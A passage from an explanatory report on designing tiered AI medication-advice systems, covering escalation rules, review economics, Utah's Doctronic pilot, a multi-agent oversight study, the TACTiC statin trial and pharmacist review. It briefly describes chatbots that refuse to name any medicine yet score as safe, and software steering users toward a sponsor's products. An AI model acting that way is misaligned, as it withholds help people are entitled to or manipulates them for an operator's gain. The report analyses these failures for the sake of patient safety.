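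Even a carefully chosen formulary needs these checks. Legion's list includes citalopram, an antidepressant, and hydroxyzine, an antihistamine used for anxiety. Each can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the risk is greater when a patient takes both, which reviewers would miss if they assessed each medicine separately.

It makes sense to escalate a drug interaction only if the possible harm is serious, or if the danger depends on information the software doesn't have, such as the patient's kidney function. Escalating every known interaction would overwhelm the pharmacist, since most long medication lists contain at least one minor interaction.

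### The model's own uncertainty

Some dangerous cases match no rule. Suppose Maya adds that only one eye is affected, that it is painful and that bright light makes it worse. These symptoms don't sound like hay fever and could come from an inflammation that threatens her sight. Even without a rule for them, a good model may detect the mismatch and escalate the case.

A designer can measure this doubt by having the model output a confidence level with each answer, or by running the same case several times and checking whether the answers agree. Confidence levels are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 95 per cent of answers given with 95 per cent confidence are right. The designer needs to check calibration separately for different medicines and patients, because thousands of easy hay fever cases can hide overconfidence about blood thinners in the overall results.

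A model can also be confident because it lacks information that would lower its confidence. For example, a steady record of monthly supplies looks like a simple renewal even if the patient's kidneys are failing. So while low confidence should raise the tier, high confidence should never override a hard stop or a serious interaction.

### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing every case would delay treatment and use up clinicians' time, so a designer needs some way to decide which cases justify it. Let *p* be the chance that the software's advice is wrong for this patient, and *H* the harm if the mistake takes effect. Without review, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. A reviewer who catches a share *d* of the errors reduces it to (1 − *d*) × *p* × *H*. But the review costs *C* in staff time, and waiting costs the patient *W*. Prior review is worthwhile when

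(1 − *d*) × *p* × *H* + *C* + *W* < *p* × *H*

which simplifies to

***d* × *p* × *H* > *C* + *W***

Every term in the formula except *d* and *p* has to be in the same unit. Money is convenient but a crude measure of harm such as a stroke. The formula assumes that catching an error prevents all its harm and that reviewers never replace good advice with bad.

The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. For simplicity, they assume that nobody is about to run out of a medicine.

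| Case | *d* | *p* | *H* | *d* × *p* × *H* | *C* + *W* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya: cetirizine for hay fever | 0.8 | 1% | $100 | $0.80 | $12 | Release |
| Tom: ibuprofen while taking apixaban | 0.9 | 50% | $2,000 | $900 | $15 | Review |
| Apixaban renewal with no warning signs | 0.8 | 0.5% | $20,000 | $80 | $55 | Review |
| Ruth: apixaban renewal with new bruising | 0.8 | 20% | $20,000 | $3,200 | $55 | Review |

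Ruth's bruises change only *p*. They may be harmless, or they may mean that her dose is now too high, she has started an interacting medicine or her platelet count has fallen. An apixaban renewal already belongs in the physician tier, so the bruising makes her case more urgent. Under Utah's proposed screening questions, her answer would trigger a referral to a physician.

The result for an ordinary apixaban renewal is much closer and depends heavily on the reviewer, and also on the wait. If a hurried physician catches only 20 per cent of errors, the benefit falls from $80 to $20 and no longer covers the $55 cost. If the patient has run out of tablets and the review takes a week, *W* might rise to $300, and under the formula it would then be better to release the renewal without review. A short interim supply avoids that choice by reducing *W*.

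The formula also shows why some dangers need a hard stop. Suppose a mistake about a suicidal patient does $1 million of harm, the reviewer catches half of such mistakes, and review and waiting together cost $100. Review is then worthwhile if the chance of error, *p*, is above 1 in 5,000. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the software's error rate is lower than that would take about 15,000 such cases without an error. A fixed rule avoids the need to estimate *p*.

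### Routing 10,000 requests

Triggers miss some requests that need a clinician and escalate some that don't. Suppose 5 per cent of 10,000 requests need a clinician. The software escalates 98 per cent of those requests (its sensitivity) and correctly releases 85 per cent of the others (its specificity).

| | Escalated | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a clinician | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Safe to release | 1,425 | 8,075 | 9,500 |
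| Total | 1,915 | 8,085 | 10,000 |

The software misses 10 escalations and makes 1,425 unneeded ones. At five minutes a case, clinicians spend about 160 hours reviewing the 1,915 escalated requests, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000. Only about one in four of the escalated requests needs their attention.

The clinicians' accuracy may matter more than the software's. If they make the right decision in 80 per cent of the 490 high-risk cases that reach them, they get 98 wrong, nearly ten times the number the software missed. Giving reviewers enough time and information may therefore prevent more errors than improving the software's sensitivity.

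Safer formularies make reviewers' work more monotonous because a larger share of the escalated requests are false alarms. If only 1 per cent of requests need a clinician, the same software escalates 98 that do and 1,485 that don't, or about 15 false alarms for every real problem.

A more cautious setting might raise sensitivity to 99 per cent and lower specificity to 70 per cent. This would halve the missed escalations to five but add 1,425 unneeded ones, or 285 for each miss prevented. At $12 a review, each miss prevented would cost $3,420. That is well worth paying to prevent a major bleed but not an afternoon of drowsiness, so the setting should vary with the medicine.

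The escalated cases alone are not enough to fill in this table, because the missed cases are among those released. Checking a random 5 per cent of released cases would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding none of the ten missed cases.

### What the software cannot see

Every trigger depends on information reaching the software. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) calls Doctronic's Surescripts data "a fill record", since it shows what pharmacies have dispensed, and a full health record "a clinical narrative". It lists six kinds of information that a full record may add:

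| Information in a full health record | Example of a mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|
| Laboratory results and trends | Renewing metformin after kidney function has worsened |
| Blood pressure and pulse readings | Renewing tablets that now lower blood pressure too far |
| Diagnoses and conditions the patient may not mention | Renewing a medicine that could harm a pregnancy |
| Allergies and adverse reactions | Supplying a medicine that caused a reaction after one dose |
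| Visit notes and hospital discharge summaries | Renewing a medicine that a hospital doctor has stopped |
| Clinicians' assessments | Overlooking a suspicion that the patient passes the tablets on to others |

The interview fills some of these gaps, because Doctronic's software also asks about new medical events and whether the patient has had the appropriate monitoring tests. But a patient can truthfully say that they had a blood test last month without knowing that their potassium was dangerously high.

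After critics objected to the lack of health records, the Office considered three options:

- **Option A, a hard requirement.** Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment, after which Doctronic would keep a record of its own.
- **Option B, encouragement.** Doctronic would have to recommend record access or a free appointment on the first or second visit. Patients could decline, and the company would record why.
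- **Option C, no change.** The pilot would continue on its existing terms.

The Office recommended Option B, partly to protect access. It cited figures showing that 22.1 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, with national estimates from 9.7 to about 25 per cent. Those figures overstate how many people Option A would exclude, because someone without a regular doctor could still take the free appointment. Option A would also protect patients less than it appears to. A video appointment doesn't measure potassium, so a patient could meet the requirement with a new record that has no laboratory results.

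The Office also argued that other services renew medicines with limited information. Emergency doctors and telehealth companies often lack a full record, and most states let pharmacists supply emergency refills from a dispensing history. The Office acknowledged that the comparison is weak because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them, while a text conversation offers neither. It also valued the data that Option B would produce about why patients decline. That data may help future policy, but it would not help a patient whose missing test result mattered.

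Its remaining argument is that the formulary already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but this isn't true of levothyroxine or, as Nonalgorithmic points out, of the heart failure medicine sacubitril-valsartan.

In August 2026, Jaiswal and colleagues published a broader objection in JAMA Internal Medicine. According to Nonalgorithmic, they noted that public materials don't show that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, and concluded that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." This applies to all three kinds of trigger. A hard stop for high potassium can't fire if the system doesn't receive a potassium result, a contraindication check can't use an unknown diagnosis, and a model may be confident because it lacks the worrying fact.

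Software can still escalate a patient when any required result is missing or outdated, provided the formulary entry specifies which results are required and how recent they must be. The Office's proposed conditions for apixaban and similar medicines already work this way. Extending that approach to levothyroxine, metformin and sacubitril-valsartan would protect the patients who most need it without affecting antihistamine users. It would restrict access less than Option A and protect these patients better than Option B.

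That solution works for blood tests because the software is set up to check for them, but it doesn't work for unexpected changes. If a hospital stopped a medicine last week, no empty field would reveal it, so the software would need access to the discharge summary or the patient would have to mention it.

Human reviewers can have the same blind spot. If only a blood test would reveal an error, a physician who sees just the interview and the dispensing record has almost no chance of catching it, however carefully they read, so *d* is close to zero. The physician will probably agree with the software, and the case will count as a success in the agreement rate. Reviewers therefore need information that the software lacked, or the time and authority to obtain it.

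### Tiered Agentic Oversight

Software can also escalate to other software. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a system in which AI agents, each a language model with an assigned role such as nurse, pharmacist or cardiologist, review medical cases for safety risks and pass difficult ones to one another. It works as follows:

1. A recruiting agent reads the case and decides which kinds of expertise it needs.
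2. A routing agent assigns the experts to three tiers, with at most three agents in Tier 1, two in Tier 2 and one in Tier 3.
3. Each agent rates the risk from low to critical, gives its confidence from 0 to 1, explains its reasoning and recommends for or against escalation.
4. If any agent in a tier, or the tier's joint opinion, favours escalation, the agents in the next tier decide whether to accept the case. If they refuse, it returns with feedback.
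5. A final agent reads all the opinions and issues a decision. The system can also request human review.

Tier 2 agents accepted 85 per cent of the cases escalated to them, and Tier 3 agents accepted about 70 per cent. Refusals reduce unneeded escalations, but each mistaken refusal blocks an escalation that was needed. For medicines, it would be safer to let the higher tier lower a case's urgency while keeping the case.

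Kim and colleagues tested the system on five safety benchmarks. Running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it outperformed a single model and every rival method on the four benchmarks listed below.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Single model | Best rival method | Tiered agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Teaming | Appropriate answers to difficult medical prompts | 48.5% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions about physical and mental health | 90.8% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
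| Medical Triage | Choices that match a specified ethical principle | 53.2% | 57.1% | 62.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Resistance to harmful requests that combine text and images | 84.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% |

The gains over a single model are substantial on Red Teaming and Medical Triage, but the lead over the best rival is under two percentage points on two other benchmarks. Results on the fifth, MedSafetyBench, are hard to interpret because the paper defines a lower score as safer but ranks higher scores as better. None of the five benchmarks tests whether a system can tell a safe renewal from a dangerous one. Newer models would probably score higher, but that wouldn't show they can make this distinction.

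One result that may help designers of medication software is that putting the strongest models in the lowest tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier, while putting the weakest models there was less safe. This is probably because a stronger model in a higher tier can't correct mistakes in cases that never reach it. Using a cheap model for the first screening and keeping the best one for escalated cases could therefore save money but make the system less safe.

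The researchers also asked six doctors to work through 20 triage scenarios and then assess the system's handling of each. With the doctors' feedback, the system's correct answers rose from 8 to 12 of 20, and no correct answer became wrong. The doctors themselves averaged 51.8 per cent. An answer counted as correct if it matched a specified ethical principle, so these scores are weak evidence of medical skill.

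The doctors agreed moderately on whether a case needed human oversight (a reliability score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement), poorly on whether the system's output was appropriate (0.26), and not at all on whether it had dealt with the main safety risks (−0.10). This disagreement is also a problem for the routing calculations, because measuring sensitivity and specificity requires someone to decide which cases truly needed a clinician.

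The system's requests for human review also show why a simple confidence threshold can fail. Agents were typically more confident when the system requested a human than when it didn't, and in most cases with confidence above 0.9, they were confident that the risk was high or critical. A rule that escalated only low-confidence cases would have let through many of the cases that most needed human review.

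Tiers of agents can't replace a clinician, partly because all the agents read the same file. If the file lacks Ruth's kidney results, neither the pharmacist agent nor the cardiologist agent has them. A human pharmacist can call her doctor's office, and a physician can examine her bruises and order blood tests. An agent whose instructions call it a pharmacist also has no licence to approve anything.

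The agents' mistakes may also overlap. If three independent reviewers each missed 2 per cent of dangerous cases, all three would miss about 8 dangerous cases in a million. If they tended to miss the same cases, all three could miss close to 2 per cent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this risk, especially for agents built on the same model.

Extra agents are still useful as another trigger. With the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system took about 19 seconds and cost roughly a tenth of a cent per case, far less than a clinician's time. At that price it could screen every case the first model would release, provided that any agent can send a case to a clinician and that the agents cannot cancel a hard stop, even if they all agree.

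## Running the non-prescription tier without supervision

The lowest tier is for patients with requests such as a non-prescription medicine for their usual hay fever. Because no clinician is involved, the software has to ask the questions a careful pharmacist would ask.

### The steps of a suggestion

An unsupervised suggestion has seven steps:

1. Identify the complaint. "Allergies" could mean an itchy nose, a rash or a swollen tongue, so the software asks Maya what she feels, when it started and whether she has had it before.
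2. Exclude warning signs, one question at a time. For hay fever they include wheezing, a swollen face and a painful eye. For a headache they include a sudden, severe onset, fever with a stiff neck, weakness on one side and a recent blow to the head.
3. Check the person's age, pregnancy or breastfeeding, long-term conditions, allergies and other medicines, including anything from a shop.
4. Choose a product from the formulary, or tell the person that they don't need one.
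5. Give the dose and the most they can take in 24 hours. For Maya, that is one 10 mg cetirizine tablet a day, with a warning that it may make her drowsy.
6. Set a time limit, such as three days of paracetamol for a headache.
7. Explain when to seek care and how urgently. Maya should call an ambulance if she struggles to breathe, but she can simply visit a pharmacist if a week of tablets hasn't helped.

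The AI gives the warning signs before it names a product because some people will close the chat once they know what to buy. If an answer at step 2 or 3 is worrying, the unsupervised process ends and the AI refers the person to a pharmacist, a physician or emergency care.

Some checks can be less precise in this tier than in a clinic. The American restrictions on naproxen, a painkiller related to ibuprofen, apply after 20 weeks of pregnancy, and a further risk to the baby's circulation begins at about 30 weeks. Software that advised pregnant women unsupervised would need to know the week of pregnancy accurately. Sending every pregnant user to a pharmacist is simpler, though some of those referrals will be unnecessary.

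### Web questionnaires as gatekeepers

The best evidence that a questionnaire can determine who may have a medicine comes from TACTiC, a six-month trial of rosuvastatin. Americans can get this cholesterol-lowering statin only on prescription. Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe, Effective Nonprescription Statin Use* reports that people aged 20 to 75 who had never worked in healthcare answered advertisements for a heart health study. They entered their medical details, medicines, blood pressure and cholesterol results into a web app, which applied the 2018 American cholesterol guidelines and gave one of three answers: "OK to use", "Ask a doctor" or "Do not use".

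The app directed anyone who received one of the first two answers to book a virtual visit with a clinician. The clinician interviewed them without knowing what they had typed, looked at verified laboratory and blood-pressure readings, and decided independently whether a statin was suitable. Participants didn't learn the clinician's conclusion. Those who qualified on their initial assessment could buy up to 90 days of tablets at a time for home delivery, and had to complete a shorter questionnaire before every reorder.

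| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| People who completed the web assessment | 12,624 |
| People told "Do not use" | 10,332 (82%) |
| People enrolled in the trial | 1,196 |
| Agreement between app and clinician at the start | 90.7% |
| Agreement at the end of treatment | 98.1% |
| Average change in LDL ("bad") cholesterol | Down 35.5% |
| Participants with a serious adverse event | 27, none related to the drug |

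This agreement rate means more than one from an ordinary review queue, where a doctor may simply go along with a renewal that software has already prepared. TACTiC's clinicians worked without seeing a recommendation, and they had test results that could expose a wrong answer.

However, the rate covers only people the app did not refuse. Clinicians never interviewed the 10,332 people it told not to use the drug, so the trial can't show how many of them could have taken it safely. Among those who enrolled, about 111 initially received an answer that differed from the clinician's. The repeat questionnaires may partly explain the later improvement, because they gave the app more chances to catch a mistake or a change in someone's health.

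The safety result is reassuring but limited by the size of the trial. When nobody in a group of *n* people suffers a particular harm, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below roughly 3 divided by *n*. Here that limit is about 1 in 400 if all 1,196 people took the drug, and higher if some did not. Severe muscle breakdown, a rare but dangerous complication of statins, happens far less often than that, so the trial was too small to measure it.

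The participants were also unusually suitable. About half of those eligible for a virtual visit enrolled, 93 per cent were 50 or older, and only 4 per cent had limited literacy. AstraZeneca, which sells rosuvastatin as Crestor, paid for the study, but an academic centre at Cleveland Clinic independently reviewed the outcomes.

TACTiC's app was a fixed questionnaire, not a chatbot. It applied set rules, so the same answers always led to the same decision. The trial is therefore good evidence for using a fixed questionnaire at steps 2 and 3, but much weaker evidence for letting a language model run the whole conversation.

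### FDA's additional-condition route

Earlier attempts to sell statins without a prescription in the United States failed. Steven Nissen, who led TACTiC, told Cleveland Clinic that those attempts had relied too heavily on people reading drug labels, which people tend not to do well. Companies had little choice, because at the time the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, could approve a non-prescription product only if buyers could choose and use it correctly from the label.

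FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) created another route. When a label alone isn't enough, a company can add a step that people must complete before they buy or use the medicine. In FDA's example, buyers of a fictional Drug X fill in a questionnaire on the company's website, which calculates their risk of a serious side effect and lets them buy the drug only if the risk is acceptable.

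To win approval, a company has to show with data that the label alone doesn't work and that the extra step does. It normally writes and improves a full label first, then tests whether ordinary people understand it, correctly decide whether the medicine is right for them, and use it properly. The FDA expects these studies to exclude almost nobody and to include people with poor literacy in proportion to their share of the population. By that standard, the 4 per cent of participants with poor literacy in TACTiC looks low.

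The rule also covers what happens after approval. FDA decides case by case how often people must repeat the step, giving the example of a questionnaire at the first purchase and every three months afterward. A company must report failures within 15 days of having the basic facts. Failures include someone getting the medicine without passing the questionnaire, someone passing but being unable to get the medicine, and someone being unable to attempt the questionnaire at all. Counting both wrongful releases and failures of access is sensible for any unsupervised system, because a system that records only wrongful releases will look better the more people it turns away.

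During the consultation, many people asked FDA to require a conversation with a pharmacist before each sale. The agency refused, arguing that this would restrict access unnecessarily if people can use the medicine safely by completing the extra step. It estimated that avoiding a doctor's appointment would save a buyer about $34 per purchase (range $0 to $67). The prescription version can stay on sale for people who can't use the technology.

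Hayes (2025), in *Convergence*, reported that the rule opening this route took effect on 27 May 2025, after the Trump administration had frozen new regulations. As of July 2026, FDA had not approved any product under the rule. Cost may be one reason, because the agency estimates that developing such a product costs $47.3 million, compared with $31.1 million for an ordinary non-prescription medicine. A consultant told Hayes that AstraZeneca would probably be the first to apply, with rosuvastatin.

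Rosuvastatin is not an obvious first choice. Theresa Michele, then head of FDA's non-prescription drugs office, told the same conference that the perfect candidate would need no laboratory tests and have simple dosing, very few serious side effects and few interactions. People can't judge their own cholesterol without a blood test, so TACTiC's app depended on them having a recent result and copying it correctly. Cetirizine would fit Michele's criteria much better, but people can already buy it with only the label to guide them.

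The rule governs a medicine sold with its own questionnaire, not a chatbot that recommends products already on the shelf, so most of the lowest tier falls outside it. A chatbot's designer could still adopt the rule's standard of proof, particularly the studies of whether people choose correctly for themselves.

### Tests of language models

People ask chatbots about medicines in their own words and often leave out facts that matter. The 200 patient questions in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* came from users of an online health service. One person asked how many ibuprofen pills they could take. Another had taken ibuprofen that morning and asked how long to wait before starting naproxen. A safe answer to either question depends on details the person didn't give.

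The paper's six scales cover dosing, treatment instructions, warnings against combining medicines, advice on how urgently to seek care, mentions of high-alert medicines, and overconfident claims. Each runs from 0, for no potential harm, to 5, for something that could kill a patient who acted on it unsupervised. An answer's overall score is its highest score on any scale.

On the treatment scale, advice to try a saline rinse scores 1, to take an antihistamine 2, to start a blood-pressure medicine 3 and to stop insulin 5. On the urgency scale, false reassurance counts as worse than excessive caution. Telling someone with severe chest pain that it can wait scores 5, while sending someone with a mild symptom to hospital scores 3.

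The study compared three general language models with three that developers had adapted for medicine. All six were small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Three other language models graded the answers. Average scores ranged only from 1.24 to 1.43, and the medical models were no safer overall. They did differ in the kinds of risk their answers contained:

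| Risk | BioMistral compared with Mistral | OpenBioLLM compared with Phi-3.5 | Med42 compared with Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident claims | +0.195 | +0.255 | No clear change |
| High-alert medicines | −0.154 | −0.086 | No clear change |
| Doses | No clear change | −0.169 | −0.125 |
| Urgency of care | −0.155 | No clear change | No clear change |

BioMistral and OpenBioLLM had extra training on biomedical text, and the paper suggests that they picked up its confident style. Med42's developers trained it on clinical instructions instead, and it did not become more overconfident. A medical-sounding name is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for this tier. However, OpenBioLLM and Phi-3.5 have different base models, so medical training may not explain the difference between them. The graders also agreed poorly about overconfidence (0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement) and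 high-alert medicines (0.19), and no clinician checked their scores.

An answer's factual accuracy was almost unrelated to its risk. For 50 of the questions, physicians had listed facts that a good answer must contain. The share of these facts missing from an answer had a correlation of −0.065 with its risk score. A model can thus include every listed fact and still tell the patient to do something risky.

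A low score doesn't always mean good advice. A chatbot that refuses to name any medicine will score well but won't help Maya. A correct warning can also score badly. If the software tells someone on apixaban not to combine it with ibuprofen, the paper's rubric can give that warning a 4 because it involves a high-alert medicine. The warning is risky because the patient could follow it by stopping the apixaban and continuing the ibuprofen. The paper cites a study of similar blood thinners in which clots and strokes rose from 1.0 to 21.6 per 100 patient-years when patients interrupted treatment. The safer wording is "keep taking your apixaban, and don't take ibuprofen".

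None of this gives a rate of unsafe advice. The nearest figure is from a 2026 study by Draelos and colleagues, which the same paper cites. Physicians tested four leading chatbots on patients' medical questions and found 5 to 13 per cent of the answers unsafe. The questions were not limited to non-prescription medicines, and newer models with a short formulary would probably do better. But even 5 per cent would be far too many in a tier whose advice nobody checks.

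A study designed like TACTiC could provide the missing figure. A pharmacist who hadn't seen the chatbot's advice would interview the same person, using their dispensing record, and decide what to suggest. Interviewing a random sample of the people the chatbot had turned away would fill the gap TACTiC left.

### The shelf and the pharmacy counter

People who buy medicine in a supermarket have to work out for themselves which warnings on the label apply to them. Software that asks "Do you take a blood thinner?" and names the common brands has an advantage over small print, at least for people who answer honestly.

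A chatbot that recommends a liquid medicine for a child should give the dose in millilitres and tell the parent to measure it with an oral syringe, because a parent with the right medicine can still give the wrong amount. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* cites an experiment in which 84.4 per cent of caregivers made mistakes measuring liquid medicine. The odds of a mistake were 4.6 times as high with a dosing cup as with an oral syringe.

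A chatbot can also be worse than no advice. It can tell a particular person that their symptoms sound harmless, which product labels don't do. Someone who would have hesitated in the shop or phoned a doctor may buy the medicine because the software seemed to have considered their case.

The pharmacy counter is, in principle, a tougher comparison for the software. Researchers test how pharmacy staff question customers by sending in trained people with a scripted complaint and recording what the staff ask. These studies have generally found that the questioning varies widely between pharmacies, and that staff ask fewer questions when customers request a product by name than when they describe a symptom. Software can ask every question every time. But a pharmacist can see that a customer asking for cough medicine is struggling to breathe, or recognise someone who bought the same painkiller last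 week.

The right baseline for judging the software depends on the medicine and the country. Software that advises on ibuprofen in an American supermarket has to do better than the label. In Britain, software that advises on a pharmacy-only medicine would replace a conversation with pharmacy staff, so it could do better than the label and still leave patients worse off.

### What goes wrong, and how to check for it

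People make honest mistakes about their own health. Before TACTiC, Nissen's team tried the same approach on 500 people. PACE-CME's *Online self-assessment to test eligibility for nonprescription statin therapy* (2022) reports that the app's decision matched a clinician's in more than 95 per cent of cases, but that only 405 people answered every question correctly. Nearly one in five therefore made a mistake, but most of these mistakes can't have changed the result. A designer can look for mistakes that would change it by altering each answer in turn and checking whether the software then suggests something dangerous. If one wrong answer is enough to cause a dangerous suggestion, the software should confirm that answer in another way, such as with a photograph of the medicine box or a dispensing record. If someone is refused and immediately goes back to change an answer, a pharmacist should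 speak to them.

Duplicate ingredients are harder to spot now that familiar brands contain new drug combinations. In July 2026, FDA approved Tylenol with Naproxen for people aged 12 and over. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) calls it the first approved non-prescription product to combine paracetamol and naproxen in a fixed dose. Each tablet contains 325 mg of paracetamol and 110 mg of naproxen, so two tablets every 12 hours provide 1,300 mg of paracetamol a day. Someone already taking 1,000 mg of paracetamol four times a day in a cold remedy would reach 5,300 mg, above the usual adult maximum of 4,000 mg.

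Pharmacy Times (2026) describes spotting such overlaps as a crucial role for pharmacists, but this tier has no pharmacist, so the software has to break every product down into its ingredients before adding up the daily total. It should also treat naproxen, ibuprofen and aspirin as overlapping, since all three can cause stomach bleeding. The brand name adds another risk, because Americans have long used "Tylenol" to mean paracetamol. A person on a blood thinner who has heard that Tylenol is the safer painkiller could now come home with naproxen. The software should recommend paracetamol by its ingredient name and tell the buyer to check that it is the only active ingredient on the box.

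Repeated purchases can do harm even if each one looks reasonable. People who take paracetamol or ibuprofen for headaches on 15 or more days a month can develop headaches from the painkillers, and then buy more. TACTiC's questionnaire before each reorder is a good check when the same company runs the software and sells the medicine. A chatbot that only names a product can't tell whether someone buys it in different shops, so it has to ask how many days in the past month they took a painkiller and send frequent users to a clinician.

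One person often buys medicine for several family members. FDA's consumer guide to the additional-condition rule, *7 Things to Know about ACNU*, tells people to complete the extra step themselves even if a relative bought the drug. A chatbot should likewise ask at the start of every conversation who will take the medicine, because the answers saved in the account may be about someone else.

A medicine that relieves symptoms can hide a serious illness. An antacid may ease the pain of a stomach ulcer or even a cancer for weeks, and some heart attacks feel like indigestion. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* cites a 2022 evaluation in which symptom checker apps missed more than 40 per cent of emergencies. It also cites a review of people who received an all-clear after a false alarm and later delayed seeking help for cancer symptoms, in some cases for years.

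Fixed warning-sign questions are the first safeguard, and a time limit is the second. The limit should run from the day the symptom began, because someone who has had heartburn for a month has already passed a two-week limit when the chat starts. The software also needs to avoid giving an all-clear. "This could be indigestion, but see a doctor if it lasts beyond Friday" is safer than "this is nothing to worry about". Sending a follow-up message on the Friday would be better still.

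Commercial steering is the failure users are least able to notice. A shop or manufacturer that runs the software earns nothing when the software advises Maya to wait a day, and may earn more from a branded combination than from a plain antihistamine. Sponsorship does not always ruin a tool. TACTiC's app refused 82 per cent of the people who completed it, although the company paying for the study sells the drug. The app's criteria came from published guidelines, and under FDA's rule a company that departed from an approved questionnaire would be illegally selling a misbranded product.

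The operator of a general chatbot has to create similar limits for itself. It can have the software name an ingredient before any brand, and track how often the advice is to take nothing. It can test for steering more directly by running the same few hundred cases twice, once with the sponsor's products on the formulary and once without. If more people get a medicine when the sponsor's products are listed, or the same people get a more expensive one, the software is steering them. Tylenol with Naproxen would be a useful test case. Contemporary Pediatrics noted in July that the manufacturer's claims for its effectiveness rested on eight studies not yet published in the peer-reviewed literature, so there was little reason to recommend it over a cheap packet of either ingredient.

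## Setting up pharmacist review

Tom, who wanted ibuprofen for his knee while taking apixaban, is a typical patient for the middle tier. He doesn't need a diagnosis, and a pharmacist with the right information can settle his case in a few minutes.

### What a pharmacist can judge

A pharmacist can find out why a dispensing record shows an odd pattern. Suppose a man is due to collect lisinopril, a blood-pressure medicine, every 30 days but has been coming every 45. He may be skipping tablets because they give him a cough, or he may have spent two weeks in hospital. Well-designed software could also ask about the late collections, but some people will more readily admit skipping tablets to a pharmacist they know.

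A pharmacist can also check the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, which Doctronic's software can't do, as David Nau, a professor of pharmacy at Ohio Northern University, pointed out in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026). A high reading suggests that the treatment isn't working, and a low one may explain why the patient feels dizzy. A physician who approves renewals remotely has no reading unless the patient owns a monitor.

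Patients mention things in conversation that nobody thought to ask about. Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist on the editorial board of Drug Topics, opposes automated renewals of psychiatric medicines because a sudden event in a patient's life may mean the treatment has to change. Someone collecting an antidepressant may mention a bereavement at the counter but leave it out of a questionnaire about side effects.

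Pharmacists don't always have these advantages. Many community pharmacists can't see laboratory results, so they are no better able than the software to renew levothyroxine. A pharmacist who works remotely also can't see the patient or measure their blood pressure. The middle tier therefore needs both remote and in-person review. A remote pharmacist can check a dose against a kidney result, but a lisinopril renewal should go to a pharmacist at a counter.

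### What the pharmacist sees and may do

*Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization* (Rose, Clemens and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every recommendation should come with a short rationale, links to its sources and a clear signal when data are missing or evidence is weak. Clinicians could accept, modify or reject each recommendation, and the system would log their decision. Nobody has yet tested the concept on patients.

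For Tom, the screen should show his request in his own words, the dates of his apixaban supplies, the interaction and the software's suggestion of paracetamol. It should also list what the software doesn't know, such as how well his kidneys work, because a tidy summary can make an incomplete record look complete. The pharmacist then has four choices:

| Decision | When it would suit Tom | What the pharmacist does |
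|---|---|---|
| Approve | Paracetamol is safe for him | Releases the advice |
| Change | He already takes a cold remedy containing paracetamol | Lowers the daily limit and records why |
| Refuse | He still wants ibuprofen | Explains the danger and tells him to keep taking apixaban |
| Escalate | He has black stools | Sends him for urgent care and alerts a physician |

A pharmacist reviewing AI advice can freely replace one non-prescription painkiller with another, but usually has to ask the prescriber before altering a prescription, so the design should include a quick way to reach the prescriber. *Establishment and application of China's first pediatric rational medication intelligent decision system* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a review system at a children's hospital in Shanghai with built-in messaging, so that doctors and pharmacists can discuss an order at any hour.

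A designer also has to decide what happens when the pharmacist doesn't answer. Tang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai where silence meant approval. Its software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024, out of about 2.6 million, and sorted them into three levels:

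| Level | What the doctor had to do | Share of flagged prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.91% |

If a pharmacist was online, prescriptions flagged for a warning-level reason went to that pharmacist, who had 30 seconds to respond before the system issued them. Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 prescriptions, or 1.12 per cent of those flagged, and 295 of these timed out. Doctors could overrule a pharmacist by writing down a reason. They rejected 60 of the pharmacists' 220 objections, and 58 of those 60 prescriptions went ahead.

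A hospital with these rules can truthfully say that pharmacists review its risky prescriptions, even though the pharmacists see very few of them and can't reliably stop the ones they oppose. In the middle tier, a case should stay on hold until a pharmacist responds. If nobody responds within a set time, the case should pass to another pharmacist, and a patient about to run out of medication should get a short interim supply.

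Pharmacists also need to be able to correct the software's rules. At the same hospital, the prescribing screen filled in a default dose of two sprays per nostril for mometasone, a steroid nasal spray, but the review software treated the two sprays as the total for both nostrils. Children aged 3 to 11 should have one spray in each nostril, so a doctor who left the default unchanged for a child that age prescribed twice the right dose without triggering an alert. Pharmacists noticed the mismatch and revised the rule in April 2024. Mometasone prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Pharmacists who reviewed only flagged cases would have missed this fault, because the software had been passing the overdoses as correct.

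### Sanya's centralised review

Sanya, in southern China, has built a larger version of the middle tier to make up for a shortage of pharmacists in village clinics. *The role of digital pharmaceutical governance in alleviating health inequality* describes a platform that links a central hospital with eight branch hospitals and 25 village clinics. Doctors still write the prescriptions, and the software checks them.

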